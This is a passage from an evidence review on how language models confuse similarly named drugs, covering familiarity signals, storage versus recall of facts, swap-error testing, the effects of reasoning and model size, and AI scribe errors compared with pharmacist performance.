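Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found directions in models' vectors that separate athletes and films a model recognizes from those it does not. Pushing the vectors along these directions could make a chat model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent details about ones it didn't. They had found the directions using the base model, so post-training probably uses a signal that pretraining created. The directions also disrupt the parts of the model that normally carry an entity's properties to the end of the prompt, where the answer forms.

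In both studies, changing the signal changed the model's behavior, which is much better evidence than a correlation. The account of Haiku is incomplete, however. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from those successes. They also had to change the features by much more than their normal range. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

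### How a similar name could set it off

A name like temocillin could produce a false signal of familiarity in the following way:

1. Because of the shared ending, the model's vector for temocillin overlaps with its vectors for common penicillins.
2. The overlap activates features for amoxicillin, or for penicillins in general, and these activate the "known entity" features.
3. The "known entity" features suppress the "can't answer" features.
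4. The model starts to answer, and the facts with the most support are mainly facts about amoxicillin.

This sequence is an inference. Mo and colleagues' finding that a drug's ending affects early layers fits the first step. The second step is crucial, but neither study of familiarity tested names that look alike. The closest evidence for it is a direction Mo and colleagues found in OLMo that controlled whether the model accepted invented drugs such as dimicillin. Nobody has checked whether this direction is the same kind of signal as the one in Haiku. The Karpathy example supports the third step, but only for people's names and in one model.

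Similar names may also distort a model's estimate of what it knows. Münch and colleagues asked 22 models to rate their own knowledge of 3,884 real species of bacteria as extensive, moderate, limited or absent. All the models agreed on only 91 species. The researchers traced many of the sharpest disagreements to the names, including spelling variants such as "terra" and "terrae" and prefixes such as the "pseudo-" in *Rhodopseudomonas pseudopalustris*. This evidence is indirect, because a rating the model writes out need not match its internal signal. A direct test would take two equally rare drugs, one whose name resembles a famous drug's and one with an unusual name, and compare how strongly each activates the "known entity" features.

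Even a perfect familiarity signal would not stop a model from confusing hydralazine with hydroxyzine. Training data contains a good deal about both drugs, so both names should count as familiar, and the signal does not indicate which drug the question is about.

### Pokémon and other false patients' records

*Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can recognize fabricated medications by putting the names of Pokémon, the video-game creatures, into medication lists. A model has probably read a lot about Pokémon, though not as medicines, so a signal that responds only to familiar names could lead the model to answer anyway, as it did with Karpathy. The test is less suited to studying mix-ups. Most Pokémon names have no class affix and no close neighbor among real drugs, so a model that accepts one has missed a fabricated drug but has not necessarily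 confused it with a real one.

Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation* describes a similar test in which each fictional patient's case included one made-up disease, symptom or medical test. The models often explained the invented term with confidence, elaborating on it in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. A one-line warning in the prompt reduced the average from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did best, improving from 53% to 23%. Much of the problem was therefore a failure to object, which a short instruction could reduce but not eliminate.

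Models also fail to object when they have the relevant knowledge. In *When helpfulness backfires* (2025), models that could match a drug's brand name to its generic name still complied with requests that made sense only if the two names referred to different drugs. GPT-4o complied with all 50 requests. This error treats one entity as two, rather than two as one. A signal for unfamiliar names would not have prevented it, because both names were familiar.

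Newer models still make up missing information. Sapio (2026), in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*, reports that Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini invented a diagnosis in 18% of cases where the researchers had left out the medical images. The models relied on assumptions about the patient's demographic group, much as a model might rely on what is typical of penicillins.

### What declining costs

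The obvious remedy is to make models decline more often, and the main objection is that they would also withhold correct answers. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and guesses the other 40 with a one-in-four chance of success. On average, it gets 70 right and 30 wrong. If it declined exactly those 40, it would get 60 right and none wrong, losing 10 correct answers but avoiding 30 errors. In medicine, avoiding those errors matters more than keeping those answers. But if the model also declined a tenth of the questions it could answer, it would lose 16 correct answers instead of 10.

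Real models do seem to make both kinds of mistake. Of the 57 models that Münch and colleagues tested on invented species, GPT-5-nano accepted the fewest, only 0.5%. But it also labelled real species as unknown about twice as often as most other models did. Some of those replies may have been appropriate, since a small model could well have no useful information about an obscure bacterium. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many correct answers the model withheld by being cautious.

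Models' answers about real species were slightly more accurate when the models claimed to know more about the species. Their balanced accuracy averaged 79.7% on species they claimed to know extensively, 76.2% on those they claimed to know moderately, and 72.6% on those they claimed to know only a little. Balanced accuracy averages a model's accuracy over the possible values of a trait, so guessing on a yes-or-no trait scores 50%. A rule that withheld every answer in the lowest group would probably discard more correct answers than wrong ones.

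Being selective helped much more for some traits. The researchers took the best model for each trait and kept only its answers about species it rated as extensively known. Accuracy on Gram staining, a standard test that sorts bacteria by their cell walls, rose from 69.5% to 98.1%, but accuracy on tolerance of extreme environments fell by 7 points.

High confidence did not rule out confusion with related species either. The researchers had an AI system with web search check a sample of new answers from the "extensive" group against published work. It found support for 21 of the 26 answers that had a clear result. Most of the contradictions concerned features such as cell shape, where a model can wrongly assume that a species is typical of its genus. Declining when unsure would not prevent those errors, because the models did not rate themselves as unsure.

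Telling a model that it can decline to answer is not always enough. With a short prompt, Llama-3-8B claimed some knowledge of 98% of the invented species. With a longer prompt that told it to answer "NA" for unrecognized species, the rate was still 97.5%. It fell to 74% only when the prompt also defined each level of knowledge by criteria such as the number of scientific articles. Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed knowledge of at most 1.5% with any of the prompts.

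How often a model should decline to answer also depends on who is asking. A pharmacist checking a dose would want a much higher confidence threshold for answering than a student looking for ideas. Kalai and colleagues point out that if nobody states the threshold, no model can be best for everyone unless it is always right.

### Why the neighbor?

A habit of guessing explains why a model gives an answer, but not why the answer describes a particular similar drug. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays in three attempts, and Haiku picked sports almost at random once the researchers had made Batkin seem familiar. If a model guessed the same way about temocillin, its errors would involve many kinds of drug. Something else must lead it to amoxicillin, such as what is typical of penicillins, the ending of the name, or interference from stored facts about amoxicillin.

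Researchers could test whether a similarly named entity influences the model's answer by asking the same question many times. Scattered answers would suggest a blind guess, while repeated descriptions of the same similarly named entity would suggest one of the other causes. The model could also confuse two entities when it knows the relevant facts about both. In Hu and colleagues' test, models often chose the wrong scientist even though they could state the deciding fact about each one separately, so a rule to decline only when a fact is missing would not have prevented those errors.

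## Are the facts missing, or stored and not reached?

A model that describes hydralazine as a treatment for itching may never have learned what the drug does, or it may have learned it but failed to recall it. The four explanations differ mainly in which of these they assume happens.

If a model's training data contains too little about a drug, the fact is missing, and hints or extra reasoning should rarely produce it. If the model has stored the fact but similar memories interfere with recall, it should often produce the fact when the question offers more help. The spelling explanation allows for both cases, because an ending like "-cillin" could fill a gap in what the model has learned or outweigh something it has stored. The guessing explanation also allows for both, but a model with no information about how patients take temocillin should decline to answer, while a model that has stored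 the answer would do better to try again to recall it.

### Testing storage and recall separately

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

To test whether a model had encoded this fact, the researchers gave it the opening of the Wikipedia article, stopping just before Paterson's name, and asked it to continue. A second version of the passage ended with a question about the bassist. The passages were typically about 100 words long and resembled the text in which the model probably first encountered the fact. The model answered each version eight times, and the researchers counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either version were right.

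To test recall, the researchers removed the passage and asked four short questions, two about the bassist and two about the band, each worded differently. They counted a model as knowing the fact only if it answered all four correctly. They asked these questions both with reasoning off and with it on, when the model wrote out intermediate text before answering. They always tested encoding with reasoning off, because reasoning might have let a model work out a fact it had not stored.

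The table gives the percentage of facts that five of the models had encoded and the percentage they knew.

| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with or without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.4 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.8 | 84.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 66.1 | 76.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 57.0 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.8 | 45.8 |

The researchers conclude that the strongest models encode 95 to 98% of the facts but cannot recall 25 to 33% of them without reasoning. The paper's results section gives the second range as 26 to 34%, which matches the detailed figures better. Even with reasoning, over 70% of GPT-5.2's failures involved facts it had encoded but could not recall.

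Models had encoded nearly as many rare facts as popular ones but had much more trouble recalling the rare ones. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-viewed pages but only 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. This suggests reading the early frequency studies differently, since in a strong current model, rarity may often make a fact harder to recall without preventing the model from learning it. A model could then answer that patients swallow temocillin even though it has stored the fact that they receive it by injection.

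GPT-5 also recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when questions followed the order of the article, but only 74.0% when they reversed it. The reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so the models could recognize answers they failed to produce. A model might similarly list a lupus-like reaction among the side effects of hydralazine, yet name the wrong drug when asked which blood pressure medicine is known for that reaction.

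### How far the result extends

The scoring accounts for some of the gap between encoding and recall. A model had to pass only one of two encoding tests, but all four recall tests. Suppose it had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of two tests 99% of the time, but all four only 66% of the time. The real results are not independent, so the effect is smaller, but it is still large. GPT-5 failed to recall about 35% of the facts it had encoded when all four recall tests counted, and about 17% when counting only the two that followed the order of the article.

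The encoding test may also give models too much help. Although the researchers chose facts that are hard to guess, a passage about a Glasgow band still narrows down who the bassist might be. A passage would help even more with a confusable pair. An article on hydralazine mentions blood pressure and arteries early on, which makes an antihistamine an unlikely subject. A model that passed would show that it can produce the fact once context has separated the two drugs. The interference explanation predicts this, but a user who types only the drug's name does not supply that context.

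Wikipedia is also an easy source, because it covers fairly prominent facts and developers probably include it in their training text. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. At the hardest levels, models had to name a little-known computer scientist's research field and one real detail of their work, such as a paper. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not do this reliably for researchers with 10 to 50 citations. Li did not test encoding separately, so the model may have stored some of these facts, but it would be rash to assume it stored 98% of them.

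*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) gives a more favorable picture of recall. Its 1,094 questions cover rare facts with more than one documented account. The three strongest models gave no verified answer to only 2.19 to 2.65% of the questions. Much more often, they gave some of the answers but not all. However, recalling one of several acceptable answers is easier than recalling the only one.

None of these studies set out to test easily confused pairs, and two left out some of the cases in which a model is most likely to confuse one entity with another. Calderon and colleagues discarded questions that could have more than one answer, and Li excluded researchers with common names shared by several people. Both choices make the marking more reliable.

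Specialist training may widen the gap between what a model stores and what it can recall. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on a specialist field reduced its score on open trivia questions from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, one of them medical, held steady or rose slightly. A model that had kept the facts but lost access to them would likely show this pattern. But the trivia and exam questions cover different facts, so the scores alone do not show that the model could still recognize the answers it had stopped producing.

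### Helping a model start its answer

A hint shorter than a whole passage can show whether a model has stored an answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them complete it. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors.

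The first token of an answer is a hint. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris. The researchers therefore paired questions that called for the same type of answer and tested each question twice, once with the first token of its own answer and once with the first token of its partner's. They matched the pairs so that the model had assigned the two tokens similar probabilities. The four models tested this way continued the correct token more confidently than the wrong one in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The models had evidently stored something about many of the answers, but the preference is modest, and the hint must also have helped by narrowing the options.

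Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, looked for stored answers without giving the models a hint. In nine Qwen and Llama models, between 16% and 47% of wrong answers came when the model had given at least a 20% probability to tokens that could begin the right answer. The share was highest in the largest models. But this measure is misleading for similar names. In about four-fifths of these cases, the model started correctly and then went wrong, as when it wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The measure counts the probability of "Adam" as support for Smith, although it supports Levine just as well. If hydralazine and hydroxyzine both start with the token "hyd", a high probability for that token doesn't show which drug the model is more likely to name. Excluding these cases lowers the share to between 2.9% and 10.2% of wrong answers.

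Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, studied how language models get from a description to a name. When given a definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times out of 21. But it picked the right word from four options, and it produced the word in all 20 attempts when told that it began with "u". The researchers then tested six open models, each on English words it had failed to produce in 21 attempts. The models produced 11.2% of these words in a further 20 attempts without a hint, 61.6% when given the correct first letter, and 4.8% when given a wrong one.

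These results suggest that a model can repeatedly give a related word even when it can retrieve the right one. But the researchers could not rule out that the letter helped only by narrowing the choice among words that fit the definition. On 300 questions that did not ask for a word, the same kind of hint recovered only 2% of the answers. Such a hint would also be of little use for many confusable pairs, since a model would need the first five letters of "hydralazine" to rule out "hydroxyzine".

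### Telling a mix-up from ignorance

To identify a mix-up, a tester has to check whether each wrong answer is true of another entity, because a score only shows how many answers were right or wrong.

A *swap-error test* uses questions about the rarer drug in each confusable pair, limited to facts on which the two drugs differ. The tester compares every wrong answer with the facts about the partner. Some answers will match by accident, because the partner is usually the better-known drug and a model that is guessing may favor well-known drugs. The test therefore needs as a control a third drug from the partner's class that appears in text about as often as the partner but has a dissimilar name. If the similar name makes no difference, wrong answers should match the control about as often as they match the partner.

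Suppose the question is about hydralazine. Its similarly named partner is hydroxyzine, and the control could be chlorpheniramine, another older antihistamine, provided it is about as common in text. The answer "It is an antihistamine" would fit both hydroxyzine and chlorpheniramine, so a question about brand names works better. Hydralazine was sold as Apresoline, hydroxyzine as Atarax and chlorpheniramine as Chlor-Trimeton. The matched first tokens in Sok and colleagues' experiment serve much the same purpose as this control.

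Here are the results of an invented test with 200 such questions, in which the model always answers.

| Answer | Number | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 120 | 60% |
| Wrong, but true of the partner | 44 | 22% |
| Wrong, but true of the control | 8 | 4% |
| Wrong, and true of neither | 28 | 14% |

The model makes 80 errors, and 44 of them are swap errors. The control suggests that about 8 of those would have occurred without the similar name. That leaves about 36 errors due to the name, which is 18% of the questions and 45% of the errors. With only 200 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the 18% runs from about 11% to 25%, and it would be wider if many of the questions were about the same few pairs.

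If ignorance alone caused the errors, the counts for the partner and the control would be similar. A tester who skipped the control would report a swap-error rate of 22%, which is close to correct in this example. That rate would be much less accurate if the partners were famous drugs that the model mentioned whenever it was unsure.

When both members of a pair belong to the same class, the control does too. For temocillin and amoxicillin, it is another penicillin whose name also ends in "-cillin". Errors caused by that ending should fit the partner and the control about equally often, so subtracting one rate from the other cancels them and leaves only the effect of the distinctive part of the name. Measuring the effect of class affixes would require a second control from outside the class.

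The test also cannot show how the similar name caused the 36 errors. The model may have relied on the spelling, its memory of the two drugs may overlap, or the drugs may appear together in text, as antazoline and naphazoline do because some eye drops combine them. To find out whether the correct facts were missing, the tester could repeat the 44 questions, each after a short passage about the drug that reveals neither the answer nor the drug's class. Correct answers would suggest that the model had stored the facts but not reached them. Hu and colleagues did something similar when they asked about each scientist separately, and found that models often erred even when they could recall both deciding facts.

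### What reasoning recovers

If many facts are stored but hard to reach, giving a model time to reason should help it recall them. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of the facts it had not encoded. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps a model reach stored facts, although a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

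Reasoning helped most with rare facts. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 percentage points for the rare pages and 11.3 for the popular ones, narrowing the gap between them from about 21 points to 12.5. Asking the Gemma models, which had no special training in reasoning, to work step by step was less successful. They gave the right answer at least once on more questions, but consistently on fewer.

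In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps with simple questions that need no working out. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another, so the extra computation helped even when the text was meaningless. On the first set, the benefit declined once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

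Real reasoning helped more than filler because it brought up related facts. The model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly, but the right one after listing the kings in order. The researchers extracted the related facts from the model's reasoning and removed any that gave away the answer. Giving the model the remaining facts with reasoning switched off recovered most of the improvement.

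The same process can reinforce a mix-up. If a model begins its reasoning about hydralazine by recalling that it is an antihistamine, the facts that follow are likely to be about hydroxyzine too. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the difference probably arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

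Even when reasoning helps a model, reasoning for longer may not help more. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, compared shorter and longer reasoning in 14 models. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at its highest setting, but its accuracy barely changed. With longer reasoning, the open model gpt-oss-20b gave wrong answers to about 25% more of the questions in one test, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. In one case, its reasoning moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", but the year was wrong.

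Prompting also adds little. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling gpt-oss-20b to "think step-by-step" improved its recall by only 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points on two sets of questions. On Hu and colleagues' scientist questions, which are closer to a test of mix-ups, more reasoning helped two of the four models a great deal and the other two hardly at all. A user therefore has reason to turn reasoning on when asking about a drug whose name resembles another's, but much less reason to choose the longest setting.

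### Larger and newer models

Larger models store more facts. Calderon and colleagues argue that size does not necessarily improve recall, because the share of all facts that were encoded but not recalled grew with model size across most of the Gemma 3 family. But this share can be low in a small model simply because the model encoded few facts. Larger models look better when recall is measured as a share of the facts each model encoded.

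| Gemma 3 model | Encoded (% of all facts) | Encoded and recalled without reasoning (% of all facts) | Share of encoded facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 6% |
| 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 24% |
| 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 37% |
| 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 47% |

In this family, then, storage and recall both improved with size. The larger models that Sok and colleagues tested also made fewer errors, but supplying the first token still corrected 40 to 50% of the errors in 13 of the 16 models, including those with 70 and 72 billion parameters.

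Li's results suggest the same for rarer facts. Across 93 open models, the logarithm of model size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy, while newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. The link with size is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Li dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. But this filter is unlikely to have created the whole trend, since the models ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

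A larger model should therefore make fewer mix-ups caused by missing facts. It is less clear whether it also makes fewer when it has stored both sets of facts. The studies of affixes and overshadowing found that size did not always help, and none of the studies of model size counted how often models swapped real entities with similar names. If missing facts decline faster than interference, mix-ups could make up a growing share of errors even as they become less frequent.

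The latest models make far fewer errors on specialist questions in general. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests knowledge of health, law, science, software and other fields, and gives each model a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% correctly and had a net score of 67, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. On an earlier version of the test, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% correctly and had a net score of 43, which implies about 24% wrong answers. The two versions use different questions, but the newer one leaves out those that had become too easy, so an easier test is unlikely to explain the improvement. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, even the best models gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones.

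Gemini 4 Carbon is better than Fable 5.2 at avoiding wrong answers. Of the questions it failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to only 4% and mostly declined the rest. Fable 5.2 failed to answer 21% of all questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to about 57% of those (12% of all questions).

No one appears to have published a swap-error test of any model released in the second half of 2026. The benchmark covers specialist knowledge broadly and does not record whether a wrong answer fits a similarly named entity, so Fable 5.2's 12% could include many mix-ups or almost none.

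## How often drug names are mixed up, and with what harm

Doctors, nurses and pharmacists also confuse drug names, so a model's error rate means little unless it is compared with theirs. *Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that preventable medication errors kill 7,000 to 9,000 people a year in the United States. Confused names account for only some of these errors, which also include wrong doses and overlooked allergies.

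### How often people confuse drug names

Similar drug names accounted for one in four of the medication errors that American health workers voluntarily reported to a national program. Articles on drug safety often present this figure as the share of all medication errors, but people may be more likely to report a striking mix-up than a late dose.

Direct observation gives a better idea of the rate. In a study published in 2003, Flynn, Barker and Carnahan checked 4,481 prescriptions at 50 American pharmacies and found 77 errors, or 1.7%. Only a handful of these errors, about one per thousand prescriptions, involved the wrong drug, and similar names may not have caused them all. But American pharmacies fill several billion prescriptions a year, so at that rate they would dispense the wrong drug millions of times.

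Most mix-ups do no lasting damage. In 2008, the US Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for medicines, reviewed more than 26,000 reports of name confusion. About 1.4% described harm to a patient, and seven described errors that may have contributed to a death. These reports were also voluntary, so the true share of mix-ups that cause harm could be higher or lower.

The best-known safeguard is mixed-case lettering, which capitalizes the letters that differ between similar names, so hydralazine becomes hydrALAZINE. In laboratory experiments, people picked the wrong name less often when names were written this way. But Zhong and colleagues (2016) found no clear drop in hospitals after 2007, when the lettering was being widely adopted. They used nine years of records from 42 American children's hospitals to look for likely mix-ups between 12 pairs of drugs.

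When a prescription states what the drug is for, staff can check the name against that purpose, and "hydralazine, for itching" is visibly wrong. Galanter and colleagues reported in 2014 on a hospital computer system that prompted doctors for a reason when a drug matched none of the patient's recorded diagnoses. The alerts stopped only one or two mix-ups per thousand alerts, and doctors who see that many false alarms may stop reading them.

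Capital letters may not help a language model. They change how the tokenizer splits a drug's name, and nobody seems to have tested whether the new tokens make two drugs easier or harder to tell apart. Stating the drug's purpose is more promising, because it adds context that fits only one of the two drugs. Sedova and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they told models whether an ambiguous name meant a company or something else.

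### One drug under two names

Most of the evidence on models concerns splitting. In the exam test described earlier, Gallifant et al. replaced generic drug names with brand names in 726 questions. Two physicians removed questions that no longer made sense, such as those where the brand was a skin cream but the patient needed an injection. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 23 models, all from 2024 or earlier.

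| Model | Original questions | With brand names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4 | 87.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.1 | 81.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.6 | 69.7 |
| Command R+ | 60.9 | 52.9 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 69.4 | 73.4 |

The average loss was about 4 points, and only two models improved, one of them Gemini 1 Pro. When asked directly, the larger models matched brand names to generic names correctly on over 97% of multiple-choice questions. So they had stored the link between the names but did not always use it, which resembles the gap between encoding a fact and recalling it.

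Part of the drop in accuracy may come from exam questions that leaked into the models' training data. Two versions of Llama-3-8B with extra training scored 80% and 85% on the original questions, compared with 60% for the ordinary version. They then lost 14 and 15 points when the drug names were changed, about twice as much as the ordinary version, as we would expect if they had memorized the questions.

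Memorization explains the difference between the two exams, MedQA and MedMCQA, less well. About 99% of MedQA's test questions overlapped with a large public collection of training text, compared with 34% of MedMCQA's. If models relied on memorized wording, their scores should have fallen more on MedQA, yet Llama-3-70B lost only 2.4 points there and 11.5 on MedMCQA. MedQA's questions often describe a patient at length, so the drug's name may matter less to the answer.

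The rarity of brand names probably contributes too. In the same collection of text, the median generic name appeared about 137,000 times and the median brand name 698 times. A model trains on far more text connecting "hydroxyzine" to facts about the drug than text connecting "Atarax" to them.

With cancer drugs, too, the models were better at matching names than at using them. GPT-4o was asked to match 2,516 brand names to generics and 367 generic names to brands, and was right about 97% of the time for brand names and 95% for generic names. But GPT-4o and two older OpenAI models all scored below 26% at detecting drug interactions in 1,000 invented patient cases. Whether the cases used brand or generic names made no significant difference to the scores, perhaps because they were already too low to fall much further. In a word-association test, however, GPT-3.5 linked brand names with effectiveness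 and a lack of side effects more readily than it did the generic names of the same drugs.

In *ColdDDI*, replacing drug names with synonyms changed a small model's answer on about 27% of drug pairs. That fell to about 15% when the prompt also listed facts about each drug, such as the enzymes that process it. Those facts stayed the same when the name changed, so the model had information that didn't depend on the name.

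But the 27% probably overstates splitting, because the researchers changed both names at once and excluded synonyms that looked much like the original. The model was also weak even with the original names. Given one pair of drugs with a recorded interaction and one without, it ranked the interacting pair higher only about 69% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. That figure fell by only about 5 points with the new names, so many of the changed answers must have gone from wrong to right. A model that is close to guessing changes its answers easily, whether or not it treats Atarax and hydroxyzine as different drugs.

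### Two drugs treated as one

Merging is the more dangerous error, but there is much less evidence on it. No published test seems to have counted how often a language model merges the pairs on ISMP's list of confused names, or on any other official list. Mo and colleagues came closest, but their evidence on real drugs was limited to single cases, such as antazoline and naphazoline.

This gap is surprising because the test would be easy to run. The lists are public, reference works supply the facts, and the swap-error test described earlier would separate mix-ups from other mistakes. A list compiled from human errors would leave out any pairs that confuse models but not people, so a tester would need to add pairs chosen for their shared tokens or class affixes.

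### What AI scribes write down

Without such a test, the best evidence of wrong drugs in practice comes from *AI scribes*, which draft the notes of medical consultations. Speech-recognition software transcribes the conversation, and a language model turns the transcript into a note for the clinician to check.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes how an AI scribe in England replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. The account follows a Guardian report on a warning from Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. Stanciuc names neither drug and gives no cause for the error. Another scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

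Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) appeared six weeks earlier and does not mention the swap. It draws on a poll of 4,039 adults and 44 stories that members of the public sent in. In one story, a scribe's summary contained a wrong diagnosis, and the patient noticed only because they worked in healthcare themselves. Such stories show that scribes make serious errors, but not how often. Healthwatch also says it is unclear whether scribes' summaries contain more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians' own notes.

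According to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), 12 of the 20 AI scribes that the province approved for purchase had, in its own tests, recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Accuracy counted for only 4% of each bidder's score, and a product could score zero on it and still be approved.

The 60% figure is the share of companies whose scribes made an error, not the share of prescriptions that scribes get wrong. Every company received the same two simulated recordings, so all 12 errors could involve a single drug that was hard to hear. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario does not say which drugs were involved or whether their names were similar. The companies also produced their notes without supervision and could have submitted the best of several attempts, which would make the scribes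 seem more accurate than they are.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) carried out a much larger test. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with real patients, through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. One AI model searched the notes for possible errors. Two models then tried to refute each of the 5,898 possible errors it rated as important, and a third settled disagreements. At least one confirmed error appeared in 31.3% of the notes.

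The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medications. It contained 111 findings, but the searches often found the same mistake more than once, and the researchers estimate that there were about 47 separate errors. Most were not mix-ups. They included missing allergies, missing drugs and a paracetamol dose written as half of what the doctor had said. Two were swaps, both by the product the researchers call Scribe C:

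- The patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but the note listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.
- The doctor prescribed Cetraben, a skin moisturizer, but the note recorded cetirizine, an antihistamine taken by mouth.

A doctor who relied on the first note would think the patient was taking a blood pressure drug and would not know about the ibuprofen when choosing other medicines.

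These two cases don't show how often drug names are mixed up, because the researchers did not search specifically for errors in drug terminology. They may have missed other swaps, and the paper describes only some of the errors they counted.

The overall error rate also depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. Fox and colleagues had one of their reviewing models examine a fifth of the notes twice. When they told it to reject any finding it could reasonably refute, it confirmed errors in 27.8% of the notes. When they told it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, the figure rose to 96.5%. A count of swapped drugs should vary less, because a reviewer can check whether anyone said the drug's name. Wrong doses and measurements, which are similarly easy to check, survived the strict review about three times as often as errors in general.

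### Mishearing or confusion?

An AI scribe can swap two drugs even when its language model doesn't confuse them. If the speech recognizer transcribes "Cetraben" as "cetirizine", the language model receives the wrong name and may simply copy it. This is more like a pharmacist mishearing a telephone order than like the errors covered by the four explanations.

The language model is at fault if the transcript has "Cetraben" and the note has "cetirizine". Both the recognizer and the language model contribute to the error if the recognizer garbles the name, for example as "set robin", and the language model replaces it with the most plausible familiar drug name instead of marking it as unclear.

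Fox and colleagues found that scribes often filled gaps in this way. One note gave a patient's inaudible name as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Another recorded an aspirin allergy after a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies. Aspirin is a standard emergency treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a doctor who believed the note might withhold it.

The names in both swaps are spelled less alike than hydralazine and hydroxyzine, which score 0.60 on the measure that compares two-letter sequences. Cetraben and cetirizine score 0.25, though they begin with the same syllable. Ibuprofen and nifedipine score 0.12 and have different class affixes, so similar spelling is unlikely to have caused that swap. Scribe C worked from recordings, so poor audio could explain either swap.

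Scribe A worked from typed transcripts, which rules out mishearing, and had about 7 allergy and medication findings per 100 notes. Scribes B and C worked from audio and had 28 and 37. This difference is consistent with mishearing causing many of the errors, but the three are different products, most of these findings were not swaps, and the researchers warn against ranking the scribes. When they used the lenient instruction, the share of suspected errors that were confirmed differed between products by about 1.2-fold, down from about 4.5-fold.

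A developer could find out whether the speech recognizer or the language model swapped two drug names by saving the recognizer's transcript and comparing it with both the recording and the note. The developer could also give the language model a correct typed transcript, and any swap that still appeared would come from the model. Neither kind of evidence is available for the Healthwatch case or the Ontario tests, so none of these swaps is firm evidence that a language model confused two similar names.

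### How models compare with pharmacists

Models can also help people catch errors. Yang and colleagues tested this with RxBench, a set of questions about 14 kinds of prescription error, taken from Chinese pharmacy textbooks. They gave 100 of the questions to models released between late 2024 and mid-2025 and to 27 hospital pharmacists, who had two hours and no reference books. For each type of question, the table compares the best general-purpose model with the principal pharmacists, the most senior group.

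| Type of question | Number of questions | Best model | Principal pharmacists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct option | 51 | 94.1% (Grok-4) | 90.2% |
| Several correct options | 10 | 80.0% (Qwen3-235B-A22B) | 23.3% |
| Short written answer (average score out of 1) | 39 | 0.43 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.32 |

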